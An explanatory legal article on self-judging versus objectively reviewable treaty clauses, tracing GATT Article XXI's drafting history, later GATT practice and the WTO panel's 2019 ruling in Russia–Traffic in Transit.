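# Self-judging and objectively reviewable activation clauses in international law

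## What makes a treaty clause self-judging?

An activation clause is a treaty clause that changes the parties' duties once a stated condition holds. Most of the familiar ones lift duties. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government set aside some of its obligations in a war or other emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and trade and investment treaties commonly let a government depart from their rules to protect its essential security. An activation clause can also create duties, as in a mutual defence treaty when someone attacks a member. The trigger condition is the fact or event on which the change depends, and the invoking state is the state that says the condition holds and relies on the clause.

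Treaties differ considerably on who decides whether the condition for activating a clause holds. It may be the invoking state, a court or arbitral tribunal, the other parties, or an expert body named in the treaty. The choice matters most when the parties disagree, which they tend to do when the clause comes into play. For example, a government may restrict imports because it sees a threat to its security, while the exporting country sees protectionism. Some recent proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence raise the same problem, because they would take effect only once AI systems do a stated share of AI research.

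A self-judging clause leaves some or all of the decision to the invoking state. Under an objectively reviewable clause, a court, panel or other body may check for itself whether the evidence shows that the condition is met. Most legal writing on the subject deals with one treaty at a time. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, attempted a general account. They defined self-judging clauses as provisions by which states "retain their right to escape or derogate from an international obligation" according to their own "subjective appreciation" of whether to use the clause. They caution that "self-judging" is shorthand and that a clause with that label may still leave a tribunal something to review. Their definition covers only clauses that release a state from a duty, although drafters could use the same wording in a clause that creates one.

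### Where such clauses appear

Schill and Briese sort self-judging clauses into four kinds by what they let a state do. Most such clauses restrict or suspend particular obligations while the state remains in the treaty. The 1986 convention between France and Djibouti on mutual assistance in criminal matters has both self-judging and objectively reviewable wording in one article. Either country may refuse to help with a prosecution if the offence is "not punishable under the law of both" states, which anyone can check against the two criminal codes. It may also refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, and the refusing state makes that assessment itself. It may likewise refuse for an offence that it "considers a political offence", so self-judging wording is not confined to security.

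The 1958 New York Convention, under which countries enforce one another's commercial arbitration awards, also belongs to this group. The authorities of the enforcing country, normally its courts, may refuse enforcement if they find that it "would be contrary to the public policy of that country". Schill and Briese class this clause as entirely self-judging, and critics once called it the greatest single threat to international commercial arbitration. But refusals on this ground have been rare, and courts in most countries read "public policy" narrowly. This record is encouraging but may not carry over to security clauses, where the decision usually lies with a ministry that wants the measure rather than a judge with no stake in it.

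A second, much rarer kind lets a state leave the treaty altogether. Under Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States questioned whether its stated reasons amounted to extraordinary events of the required kind. The duty to give reasons allowed other governments to contest those reasons without going to court.

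A state can also use self-judging words to limit its consent to a court's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, hears some cases because governments have accepted its jurisdiction in advance by declaration. Some of those declarations exclude matters of domestic jurisdiction "as determined by" the declaring government. Schill and Briese's last category is reservations, statements by which a state joining a treaty excludes or alters some of its terms for itself. A self-judging reservation lets that state decide how far the exclusion reaches.

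### From "necessary" to "shall find"

Adding the words "that it considers" can make a reviewable treaty clause self-judging. Schill's *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement* compares two US investment treaties, which protect each country's investors in the other's territory. Such treaties often let investors take the host government to arbitration. The 1995 treaty with Albania exempts "measures necessary for" the protection of a party's essential security interests, while the 1998 treaty with Mozambique exempts measures "that it considers necessary for" the same purpose. The wording is otherwise the same. A tribunal applying the Albanian treaty decides whether the measure was necessary, but one applying the Mozambican treaty has to start from the state's own view.

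Schill and Briese argue that a treaty clause cannot be presumed to be self-judging. States sign treaties to cooperate, so drafters who want to leave a decision to the state must write that into the clause, even on a sensitive subject, with wording such as "considers", "determines" or "in the state's opinion". The ICJ reasoned this way in 1986 about a clause that used only the word "necessary", and investment tribunals later followed.

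The words "it considers" do not necessarily apply to everything that follows them, either. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1992 had a security exception modelled on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world treaty on trade in goods. Its chapeau, the opening words that govern the numbered items below, covers action that a party "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The items require that the action relate to the arms trade or to nuclear non-proliferation, or that the party take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Schill and Briese read the exception as letting the state judge necessity, while a tribunal can establish objectively whether there was a war or whether the goods were arms.

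The grammar of "it considers necessary" does not settle whether the state also decides what counts as its "essential security interests". Bahmaei and Sabzevari (2022), in *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche*, break a security clause into a permissible aim and a link between the measure and that aim. In their view, "it considers necessary" lets the state judge the link but leaves the aim to the tribunal. Schill and Briese are less sure, and allow that the state's discretion may extend to deciding which interests are essential. The difference may matter little in practice, since Bahmaei and Sabzevari find that tribunals have accepted a broad range of security interests.

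Some treaties go further by adding a footnote. Article 23.2 of the 2007 free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea has much the same main text as the Mozambique treaty, but its footnote says that if a party invokes the article in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". Bahmaei and Sabzevari call this fully self-judging, since the state appears to decide every element. Sauvant, Ong and colleagues (2016), in *The rise of self-judging essential security interest clauses in international investment agreements*, report that the United States stopped using the footnote after 2007 but other countries continued to use it. Australia and South Korea put one in their 2014 trade agreement, so Bahmaei and Sabzevari are wrong to describe such clauses as exclusively American.

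The 2005 economic agreement between India and Singapore makes a party's decision "taken on security considerations" "non-justiciable", and no arbitral tribunal may review its merits. Other governments have limited their discretion by attaching conditions to the security exception. Sauvant and colleagues cite the investment treaty between Japan and South Korea among those that keep the words "considers necessary" but forbid, for example, using the exception arbitrarily or to avoid treaty obligations.

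| Wording | Example | What the state decides | What a tribunal may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | US–Albania, 1995 | Nothing conclusively | The security interest and the need for the measure |
| "considers necessary", no list | US–Mozambique, 1998 | Necessity; arguably also which interests are essential | Good faith; arguably whether the interest concerns security |
| "considers necessary", with a list | NAFTA, 1992 | As in the Mozambique treaty | As in the Mozambique treaty, plus whether a listed circumstance exists |
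| "considers necessary", with conditions | Japan–South Korea | Necessity | Good faith, plus whether the state met the conditions |
| "shall find that the exception applies" | US–South Korea, 2007 | Every element | Whether the state invoked the clause; good faith is in dispute |
| "non-justiciable" | India–Singapore, 2005 | The merits of its security decision | On a literal reading, perhaps whether security considerations lay behind the decision |

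### Jurisdiction, justiciability and standard of review

Governments that defend a self-judging clause often say only that the matter is not for the court to decide. This claim can mean several things, with different consequences.

A state can invoke a self-judging clause as an objection to jurisdiction, the court's power to hear the dispute. International courts have that power only because states consent to it, and a state that has excluded any matter it determines to be domestic has withheld part of its consent. If the objection succeeds, the case ends before the court examines the facts.

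Calling a clause self-judging can be a claim about justiciability, which is whether a court or panel can decide a question at all. A tribunal may have jurisdiction over a dispute and still hold that there is no legal standard for deciding one question within it, or that the parties have excluded that question from review. The India–Singapore text is an example. A tribunal under that agreement could presumably still rule on whether a measure broke the ordinary rules, but would have to accept the security decision as given.

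The claim that a clause is self-judging can also be an argument about the standard of review, meaning how closely the court checks the state's decision. In that case the invoking state still has to appear and give some explanation of its decision, and the only issue is how demanding the judges may be. Schill and Briese concluded from the practice up to 2009 that "considers" wording generally affects only the standard of review. Bahmaei and Sabzevari agree. They rely on the ICJ's point that a security exception is itself an article of the treaty, so a dispute about its meaning falls under the treaty's clause on disputes unless the parties have provided otherwise.

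The US–South Korea footnote fits none of these neatly. It refers to "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter", which presupposes a sitting tribunal with jurisdiction, and it prescribes what that tribunal must find.

Courts sometimes review government decisions leniently even where the treaty has no self-judging words. Under the European Convention, an emergency must exist as a matter of fact and the government's measures must be "strictly required", yet the European Court of Human Rights regularly allows governments a wide margin in judging both. Schill and Briese call this deference and distinguish it from discretion, which the treaty grants and a tribunal cannot override without exceeding its powers. Judges choose whether to defer and can defer more or less from one case to the next, so a government may do equally well under either but can rely only on discretion. Leaving "it considers"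 out of a clause therefore does not guarantee strict review, because the judges decide how strict to be.

### Good faith, and the duty that depends on one party's will

In 1957 Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the ICJ, objected to declarations in which a government accepts the court's jurisdiction but keeps the right to determine what it has accepted. He wrote that an instrument that lets a party decide whether its own obligation exists is "not a valid and enforceable legal instrument" but a statement of political principle. It is like a tenant's promise to pay rent only in months when the tenant considers payment convenient, which gives the landlord nothing. Bahmaei and Sabzevari apply the argument to investment treaties. They reason that if a government could excuse itself at will, it would be bound to do little more than cite national security.

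Schill replies that treaties differ from unilateral declarations because all the parties have agreed to the self-judging words. This seems right as a point about validity, but it does not show how much of the duty is left, and having more parties agree to the words does not strengthen the duty.

Lawyers usually derive the remaining limits on a self-judging clause from good faith. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and using an exception is part of performing the treaty that contains it. Article 31 requires treaties to be interpreted in good faith too, according to the ordinary meaning of their words in context and in light of their object and purpose. Reading "it considers" to let a state escape every other obligation would fit badly with that object and purpose.

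Good-faith review comes from these rules. A tribunal asks whether the state used its discretion honestly and for the clause's purpose, not whether the state was right. A government that bans a foreign supplier's equipment out of a sincere but exaggerated fear of sabotage should pass, while one that cites sabotage to shelter a domestic manufacturer should fail if that motive can be proved. Schill and Briese compare this with how national courts review officials who hold discretionary powers, where judges examine the purpose and procedure of a decision but not its substance. In 2019 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made the idea more definite by requiring, at a minimum, that the measure be plausible as protection for the interests the state names.

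Bahmaei and Sabzevari think states cannot contract out of good faith, although the US–South Korea footnote might suggest otherwise. They point out that a party must first "invoke" the exception, and that good faith applies to invoking a right. They also argue that an attempt to abolish good faith by treaty would undermine the principle that makes all treaties binding, including that one. The US Congressional Research Service wrote of the US–South Korea agreement that each government would expect the other to apply the provision in good faith.

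The last argument shows only that the duty of good faith survives, not that an arbitrator may enforce it. Two governments can owe each other good faith and still agree that no tribunal will review whether they acted in it. Likewise, an expectation between governments does not by itself give a tribunal the power to review their conduct. Sauvant and colleagues take the more cautious view that most self-judging clauses can be challenged on good-faith grounds, "except perhaps" those with the footnote. On the text alone, clauses with the footnote seem to rule out such challenges more firmly than "perhaps" suggests.

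### How common the clauses are

The best counts come from investment agreements, which include both investment treaties and trade agreements with investment chapters. In a June 2022 article, Bahmaei and Sabzevari used the database of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) to count 148 agreements with self-judging security exceptions since 2005. Sauvant and colleagues had earlier found 222 among 1,861 agreements concluded before early 2016, or about 12 percent. The earlier count is higher because the studies differ in scope, so the two figures do not show a decline. Sauvant and colleagues went back to 1992, drew on several databases and direct contacts with governments, and included 95 narrow clauses in which the state judges only specified subjects, typically the disclosure of information.

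Sauvant and colleagues found that the share of new agreements with a self-judging security clause rose from almost zero in 2000 to over 60 percent in 2015. By early 2016, at least 134 countries, the source of 99 percent of the world's outward foreign direct investment, had accepted at least one such clause. Of the 222 self-judging clauses, 190 were plain "it considers" clauses, 17 had conditions attached, and 15 had the "shall find" footnote.

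The figure of 148 is almost certainly too low by now. UNCTAD's *International investment agreements database update* (2026) records at least 44 new agreements in 2025, and UNCTAD's *UN Trade and Development Rolls Out Most Significant Upgrade* (2025) reports that the organisation has now mapped the contents of more than 2,800 agreements, over 200 of them added in that upgrade. UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) breaks recent treaties down by dozens of features but gives no separate figure for self-judging security clauses. It counts 3,323 agreements concluded by the end of 2024, with at least 2,625 in force. Treaties from the 1990s and 2000s still dominate this stock, and many of them were written before self-judging wording became common.

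## Why does GATT Article XXI say "which it considers"?

The "it considers" wording that spread through investment treaties after 2000 dates from 1947, when the GATT's negotiators wrote it into Article XXI, the agreement's security exception. The article opens with "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", followed by three paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), no party has to supply information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c), which does not contain the word "considers", lets a party carry out its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, as when the Security Council orders sanctions.

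Most of the argument has been about paragraph (b). Its chapeau lets a party take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also meet at least one of the conditions in three subparagraphs: it must (i) relate to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or their source materials; (ii) relate to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment; or (iii) be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

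NAFTA's exception copied this structure, so it is also unclear how much of that exception "it considers" covers. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the WTO panel that decided Ukraine's complaint accepted that the grammar could let the invoking state judge everything, including whether there is a war or an emergency. Both sides of the argument have therefore gone back to the drafting records.

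### One list of exceptions becomes two

In 1946 governments began negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO). They decided to bring the charter's tariff provisions into force early through a separate agreement, the GATT, which would take its text from the charter. The ITO never came into being, but the drafts of its charter are the main evidence of what the negotiators meant by Article XXI.

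The US draft of September 1946 had a single list of exceptions, which applied only to the chapter on commercial policy. Once the ITO had ruled on the meaning of the security items, any "justiciable issue" arising from the ruling could go to the ICJ. Under this first American plan, then, bodies other than the state invoking the exception would interpret it.

The New York draft of February 1947 kept the single list of exceptions, with public morals and health alongside fissionable materials, arms and wartime measures. A condition at the top of the list prohibited arbitrary discrimination and any "disguised restriction on international trade" under every item. The security items did not leave any decision to the state.

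In May 1947, at the next round of talks in Geneva, the United States proposed moving the security items to the end of the charter, where they would override all of it. The condition about discrimination and disguised restrictions stayed with the ordinary exceptions, which became GATT Article XX. These changes made the security exception much more powerful, and the US delegation had to decide who would control its use.

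### "And to relate to"

*Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* (Pinchis-Paulsen, 2019) uses the US archives to reconstruct a dispute within the US government. The State Department was defending the trade charter, while the armed services departments wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. The WTO panel drew on another archival study, by Vandevelde, for its account of the US delegation's discussions. The War Department's representative proposed a paragraph that would have given every member an independent power of interpretation and kept the exception out of the charter's disputes procedure, but the delegation rejected it.

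That left two versions. One protected any action that a member "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, and the other kept "relating to" from the New York draft. In the first, both infinitives depend on "consider", so the member judges both whether the action is necessary and whether it relates to arms, fissionable materials or an emergency. In the second, "relating to" describes the action itself, so somebody else can check whether the action relates to one of those subjects.

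Suppose a government restricts imports of watches because its watchmakers could make bomb fuses in a war. Under "and to relate to", the government's belief that the restriction relates to military supply would be conclusive. Under "relating to", the government would still decide whether the restriction was necessary, but another body could find that watches are not military supplies.

Supporters of the wider phrase wanted to preserve American freedom of action. Their opponents expected other countries to use the same freedom to escape the Charter, and one opponent said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to allow that. Some also thought the United States would not need such a right in practice. The delegation voted for "relating to" in July 1947.

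The proposal that followed appears in the United Nations' *Draft Charter* (1947). It protected any action that a member "may consider to be necessary" to its essential security interests, followed by a list of subjects that used the words "relating to". The new wording gave the state a say over necessity but not over the listed subjects. By late August, drafting committees had shortened the phrase to "considers necessary", put the subparagraphs in their present order and added "directly or indirectly" to the one on military supplies. This text went into the GATT in September.

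### What the other delegations heard

The United Nations' *Verbatim Report. Thirty-Third Meeting of Commission A* (1947) records the other governments' discussion of the exception on 24 July 1947. The Dutch delegate said he could not tell what "emergency in international relations" or "essential security interests" meant, and feared "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". He pointed out that peace treaties from the Second World War were still unsigned, and that his country might call that an emergency and build up its agriculture regardless of the rules.

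John Leddy answered for the United States that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests would "permit anything under the sun", so the drafters had tried to limit it. He said nobody could deny a member the right to determine its own security interests in wartime. The Americans meant "other emergency" to cover above all their own position before they entered the war in 1941, when they already had their imports and exports under rigid control. Leddy called the text a balance between a rule so tight that it would prohibit genuine security measures and one so broad that countries would adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

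Later lawyers, including the 2019 panel, have relied heavily on this answer. But *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) points out that the text under discussion was the New York draft, which did not contain "considers". Leddy was explaining the limits of an exception that did not yet expressly leave anything to the member's judgment. His answer is still relevant because the new American wording was already before the conference, but it is weaker evidence about "considers" than it first appears.

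The Norwegian chairman gave the Dutch delegate a different assurance, that the ITO's "atmosphere" would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse once the organisation was running. This can be read to mean that political pressure, rather than judges, would restrain members. But Pinchis-Paulsen argues that the organisation's complaints procedure was a crucial part of that atmosphere.

The meeting then discussed whether a country harmed by a security measure would have any redress. Leddy said that nobody could challenge an action under the exception as a violation of the charter, but that an injured member could still "seek redress of some kind" under the general complaints article, which applied to every provision. Trade lawyers now call this a non-violation complaint, in which a country argues that a measure has taken away a benefit the country could reasonably expect from the agreement,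 whether or not the measure broke a rule. Australia had wanted a written note to confirm the point but dropped the request after hearing Leddy.

Leddy's statement can support either a self-judging or a reviewable reading of Article XXI. If nobody can call a security measure a violation, the state's own judgment seems final. But Leddy was describing an action that fell under the exception, and he did not say who would decide whether an action qualified.

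### How much the drafting record proves

The drafting record counts most strongly against the claim that a state may decide for itself whether there is an emergency or whether goods are military supplies. The delegation that wrote "which it considers" rejected two ways of giving states that power, first a separate paragraph and then the phrase "and to relate to". Pinchis-Paulsen found that US officials described a two-step analysis after the final ITO conference in Havana. A member would decide what its essential security interests were and whether its measure was necessary to protect them. Whether the measure fell within a listed circumstance was a question of fact.

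Other evidence suggests that the security exceptions were meant to be self-judging. A committee at Geneva deleted the clause on referring security questions to the ICJ. *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018) quotes a US document of 15 September 1947, according to which members will be able to apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine". The passage includes a reference to the Senate Finance Committee, so it may have been written to reassure senators. But it is an official American description of the text, written about two months after the vote, and it mentions no limit.

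The vote is limited as evidence of what the treaty means because only Americans took part. A treaty means what its parties agreed, and the Vienna Convention treats drafting history as a supplementary aid to establishing that. Pinchis-Paulsen does not argue that internal US papers show the common intention of all the governments, and notes that the other delegations never discussed the questions that had divided the Americans. Those delegations had only the text and Leddy's explanations, which show fairly clearly that the list was meant to limit the exception. They show less clearly whether an outside body could reject a government's claim to have stayed within that limit.

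### Practice before 2019

Governments rarely tested the clause. *The Security Exception in WTO Law* (Voon, 2019) cites a 1987 count by the GATT secretariat, which found that in forty years the parties had discussed one case under the subparagraph on military supplies and eight under the one on war and emergencies.

In an early case, Czechoslovakia challenged US export controls in 1949. The United States had licensed exports to Eastern Europe since 1948 to keep out goods that would add to the region's "military potential". Czechoslovakia argued that this was much broader than Article XXI, which refers to supplying a "military establishment", because practically anything can add to a country's potential. The United States declined to name the goods it considered most strategic but gave figures for approved licences to show that it had been selective. Britain said that "every country must be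 the judge in the last resort" of its own security. Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions.

Governments had different reasons for their votes, so the result doesn't necessarily show support for self-judging. Cuba, for example, said that the complaint lacked a factual basis and that the United States had justified its case, which implies that a justification was needed.

Two years later the US Congress restricted dairy imports under a defence statute that borrowed the language of Article XXI. Canada remarked that national security had little to do with imports of cheese, and Denmark agreed. The US administration admitted that the restrictions broke the GATT and did not defend them as security measures. An agriculture official had already warned Congress that a security defence would give other countries "a good excuse" to shut out American farm products. The GATT parties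 allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour in response, and renewed the permission every year until 1959.

Sweden went further in 1975, when it announced import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Its shoe industry was shrinking, and the government said that it needed a minimum of domestic production in case of war. It claimed to be acting in "the spirit of Article XXI", perhaps because subparagraph (iii) covers action taken during a war or emergency, and Sweden was preparing for a future one. Several governments doubted the justification. Sweden offered to consult them, though it said that Article XXI did not require this. No panel examined the quotas, and Sweden ended those on leather and plastic shoes in 1977.

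### The Falklands and the 1982 Decision

In 1982, during the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, the European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. The Communities said they were exercising inherent rights that Article XXI merely reflected and that required no notification, justification or approval. The United States agreed that each party judges what its security requires. Spain accepted that Britain could rely on the emergency subparagraph but doubted that countries outside the fighting could.

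Argentina asked for a formal interpretation of Article XXI, including on whether a country not involved in a conflict may decide for itself that an emergency exists. The parties could not agree on one. Instead, on 30 November 1982, they adopted a procedural decision to apply until they made one. In it, they asked governments to inform the others of security measures "to the fullest extent possible" and to consider the interests of third parties the measures might affect. The decision also provides that all affected parties "retained their full rights" under the GATT, but it did not settle whether those rights include having a panel review a government's use of Article XXI.

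### Nicaragua and the power to block a panel

In May 1985 the United States banned all trade with Nicaragua and invoked the emergency subparagraph. Nicaragua said it was absurd to suggest that a country its size could threaten American security, and asked for a panel. Under the rules of the time, the GATT parties needed a consensus to set up a panel, fix its terms of reference and adopt its report. The government facing the complaint was part of that consensus, so it could block the panel, limit what the panel examined or keep the report from taking effect.

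The United States used this power to insist, as a condition of accepting a panel, that the panel not examine "the validity of or motivation for" US reliance on Article XXI. The panel therefore reported in 1986 that it could find the United States neither in compliance with the GATT nor in breach of it.

The redress that Leddy had described in 1947 was still available in principle, since both governments agreed that invoking Article XXI did not exclude a non-violation complaint. The panel also declined to rule on the non-violation complaint. Even a finding in Nicaragua's favour would not have obliged the United States to lift the embargo, and the panel saw no decision by the GATT parties that could restore the lost trade advantages. Nicaragua, which had meanwhile won a judgment against the United States at the ICJ, wanted firm recommendations and would not support adopting the report, and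 the parties never adopted it.

This procedure makes statements from the period poor evidence of what Article XXI means. A government that could block any panel risked nothing by declaring itself the sole judge of its own security, because it could prevent a ruling on the claim. Its opponents had little to gain from a formal complaint, so their silence does not show that they agreed. The WTO panel gave no weight to such silence and cautioned that statements made before April 1989 must be understood in light of the consensus rule.

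That month the parties changed the rule so that a complainant would get a panel no later than the second GATT Council meeting at which its request was on the agenda, unless the Council decided otherwise. Yugoslavia got a panel under this rule in March 1992, after the European Communities had withdrawn trade concessions over the fighting there. The Communities thought the timing wrong and asked whether the panel's work could wait, but the Council gave the panel standard terms of reference, which did not exclude Article XXI. Yugoslavia broke up before the panel could proceed. Two early WTO panels also produced no ruling. The Communities suspended their case over US sanctions on Cuba to negotiate, and a panel that Colombia requested against Nicaragua in 2000 never had any members.

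Governments also changed their views depending on which side of a dispute they were on. In 1985, Nicaragua insisted that the GATT could judge the American embargo. In 2000, defending its own tax on Colombian goods, it maintained that the country taking a security measure "should be the sole judge". Under the Vienna Convention, later practice counts towards the meaning of a treaty only if it establishes that the parties agree on that meaning. The WTO panel surveyed seven decades of practice and found no such agreement.

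In practice, governments seem, if anything, to have let each state define its interests while expecting some connection with the facts. In the debate on Nicaragua, Sweden accepted that each country defines its own essential security interests but criticised the American interpretation as "too far-reaching". India wanted a "genuine nexus" between the security interest and the trade measure. Most uses of the emergency subparagraph concerned armed conflict or an acute international crisis, which suggests that governments felt bound by the list even when no panel could hold them to it.

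In 1982 the European Union's predecessor said that security measures needed no justification. By 2018 the European Union was arguing that "which it considers" qualifies only the word "necessary" and that a panel must objectively check whether the conditions in the subparagraphs are met. According to Voon, the United States held that once a government invokes Article XXI, a panel can only note that it has done so.

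## What did the panel decide in Russia–Traffic in Transit?

The first panel to choose between these readings of Article XXI heard a dispute about overland freight. The direct road and rail routes from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic cross Russia, which restricted them in 2014 and again in 2016. GATT Article V requires each WTO member to let other members' goods cross its territory by the most convenient routes. Ukraine complained that Russia was breaking this rule. Russia replied that it was protecting its security and that a panel had no power to review that claim.

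### The restrictions and the complaint

The WTO panel traced the dispute to the breakdown in relations between Russia and Ukraine that followed Ukraine's change of government in February 2014. Ukraine had taken part in early talks on the Eurasian Economic Union, the customs union that Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan founded that year. The new government instead signed the political part of an association agreement with the European Union in March. Several countries imposed sanctions on Russia over the events in Ukraine, and in August Russia retaliated by banning many of their agricultural products.

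The first transit restrictions, in November 2014, reinforced this ban. Russia stopped the listed animal and plant products from travelling through Belarus and across Russia to other countries, and required them to enter at designated Russian checkpoints instead.

On 1 January 2016, the day Ukraine and the European Union began to apply the trade part of their agreement, Russia closed the direct route for freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan. The freight had to enter Russia from Belarus instead, with identification seals and registration cards. On 1 July 2016 Russia extended the rule to freight for the Kyrgyz Republic and banned the transit of goods on which the Eurasian Economic Union charges import duty and goods on Russia's import-ban list. The Kazakh and Kyrgyz governments could ask for exemptions, but Ukraine said that Russia had never granted one.

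Ukraine asked for consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO complaint, on 14 September 2016. The talks failed, and in March 2017 the WTO set up a panel, chaired by Georges Abi-Saab, a former Appellate Body member. Seventeen other WTO members joined as third parties, which may put arguments to a panel but are not bound by its ruling.

Russia did not defend the restrictions under Article V. It said that an emergency in international relations had arisen in 2014, that the restrictions were its response, and that Article XXI left the whole assessment to Russia. It therefore objected to the panel's jurisdiction, arguing that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked the article.

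The United States supported Russia in part. It first wrote that the panel lacked authority to review Russia's invocation of Article XXI. Later it accepted that the panel had jurisdiction over the complaint but called the dispute non-justiciable, arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security. Ukraine treated Article XXI as an ordinary defence that Russia had to prove. It argued that letting the invoking state settle the matter by itself would let that state decide its own case.

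### How far "which it considers" reaches

The panel's reasoning on Article XXI starts at paragraph 7.53, with the principle that an international tribunal decides how far its own jurisdiction extends. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) lists the special procedures that apply to particular agreements, and none of them concerns Article XXI. The panel therefore held, at paragraph 7.56, that Russia's invocation of the article fell within the panel's terms of reference.

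This did not resolve Russia's plea, because Russia argued that the wording of Article XXI put its measures outside a panel's jurisdiction. The panel had to interpret the clause before it could decide whether it had jurisdiction to apply it (7.57–7.58).

In paragraph 7.63, the panel set out three possible readings of "which it considers". On the narrowest reading, Russia could judge only whether its transit restrictions were necessary. On the middle one, it could also decide which of its security interests were essential. On the widest, it could also decide whether there was an emergency at all. Russia needed the widest reading to defeat the panel's jurisdiction.

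The panel accepted in paragraph 7.65 that the grammar allowed the widest reading, but rejected that reading because the three subparagraphs are meant to limit the circumstances in which a state may use its discretion. The panel could not see what use these limits would have if the state alone decided whether it had met them. Lawyers call this reasoning *effet utile*, the presumption that every part of a treaty has some effect.

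The panel then asked whether an outsider can check the matters in the subparagraphs (7.66–7.77). The first two use "relating to", which the Appellate Body had read in Article XX to require a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A tribunal can test for that. The third uses "taken in time of", which requires only that the measure was taken during the emergency, and a tribunal can check this by comparing dates. Whether a war exists is plainly a question of fact, and the panel treated "other emergency in international relations" the same way.

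The panel also relied on the purpose of the WTO agreements, which is to make trade relations secure and predictable. It said in paragraph 7.79 that the widest reading would make a member's obligations depend on a "mere expression of the unilateral will" of that member. The panel called this a potestative condition, the civil-law term for such an arrangement. Lauterpacht had raised the same objection in 1957.

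The panel concluded at paragraph 7.82 that "which it considers" does not cover the circumstances in subparagraph (iii), and added that the drafting history confirmed this. Russia's plea therefore failed, as did the American argument on justiciability to the extent that it relied on the same reading. The panel also rejected the American suggestion that security is a political question unsuited to judges. It followed the ICJ, which hears any case that depends on a legal question, regardless of the political context.

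### What counts as an emergency

The treaty does not define "emergency in international relations", so the panel derived a definition from the surrounding text. "War or other emergency" implies that war is one example of a larger class, and the neighbouring subparagraphs deal with nuclear materials and military supplies. An emergency must therefore raise the same sort of concerns, which the panel described as defence and military interests or the maintenance of law and public order. Political or economic differences between states are not enough by themselves, however serious (7.74–7.75).

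The panel's definition of an "emergency in international relations", at paragraph 7.76, covers armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", and general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". The last two categories are much looser than the first two. Almost any period of poor relations between rival powers could count as heightened tension, so in practice the limit is the requirement that the situation involve a military or public-order interest. A dispute over subsidies would not meet that requirement, even if both governments called it a crisis.

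Panels normally decide whether a measure breaks a rule before they turn to the exceptions. Before applying the definition, this panel decided to address the exception first, reasoning at 7.108 that an emergency radically changes the facts against which the measure would be judged. It also saw no need to determine how far the restrictions departed from Article V. That comparison helps show whether a measure was necessary, which the panel was going to leave to Russia to decide.

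### Finding an emergency without Russia's evidence

Russia would not say what the emergency was. It said it wanted to "keep the issues such as wars, insurrections, unrests, international conflicts" out of the WTO. It also invoked Article XXI(a), the paragraph on withholding information. Ukraine said that Russia had not told it or the panel what the emergency was and so had not proved its defence.

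At the second hearing Russia put what it called a hypothetical question. It asked whether there would be an emergency if unrest broke out in a neighbouring country close to the border, that country lost control of the border, refugees crossed it, and the neighbour and others imposed sanctions without UN authority. When the panel asked how closely this matched the real situation, the Russian representative pointed to a report on trade policy that Ukraine had submitted to the WTO in 2016, in which Ukraine blamed its poor economic performance on the annexation of Crimea and "the military conflict in the east".

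Ukraine objected that WTO rules forbid the use of these policy reports as a basis for dispute settlement. The panel allowed Russia's reference because Russia used it only to identify the situation it meant. In paragraph 7.119, the panel listed what Russia had conveyed about the emergency: when it began, that it involved Ukraine, that it affected the security of Russia's border with Ukraine, that it had led other countries to impose sanctions on Russia, and that it was publicly known. The panel found this sufficient "in the particular circumstances of this dispute".

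The panel itself drew the evidence of an emergency from public sources (7.122). A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2014, passed by 100 votes to 11, showed international concern about Ukraine's territorial integrity. Another, of December 2016, condemned the "temporary occupation" of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. The sanctions against Russia were further evidence of the situation's gravity. Russia had introduced all its restrictions after the emergency began, so it had taken them "in time of" an emergency (7.124).

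This evidence strongly supports the existence of a crisis but is weaker on when it became an armed conflict. The 2016 resolution came five months after the last of the restrictions, and more states abstained (77) than voted for it (70). But the panel did not need to find an armed conflict at every date, because heightened tension is enough under its definition, and nobody seriously disputed that relations had been in crisis since early 2014.

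The panel did not decide who was responsible for the emergency because it considered the question irrelevant (7.121). As a result, a trade panel did not have to rule on the annexation of Crimea. The panel's reasoning also implies that subparagraph (iii) does not prevent a state from relying on an emergency it caused.

Ukraine itself had submitted both resolutions as exhibits. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) reports that when the panel circulated its draft to the two sides, Ukraine asked it to record that Russia had never relied on them. The panel refused. It accepted that it must not make a party's case for it, but said that it could develop its own reasoning from the evidence on file. When WTO members adopted the report, Ukraine complained that the panel had "made the case for the respondent".

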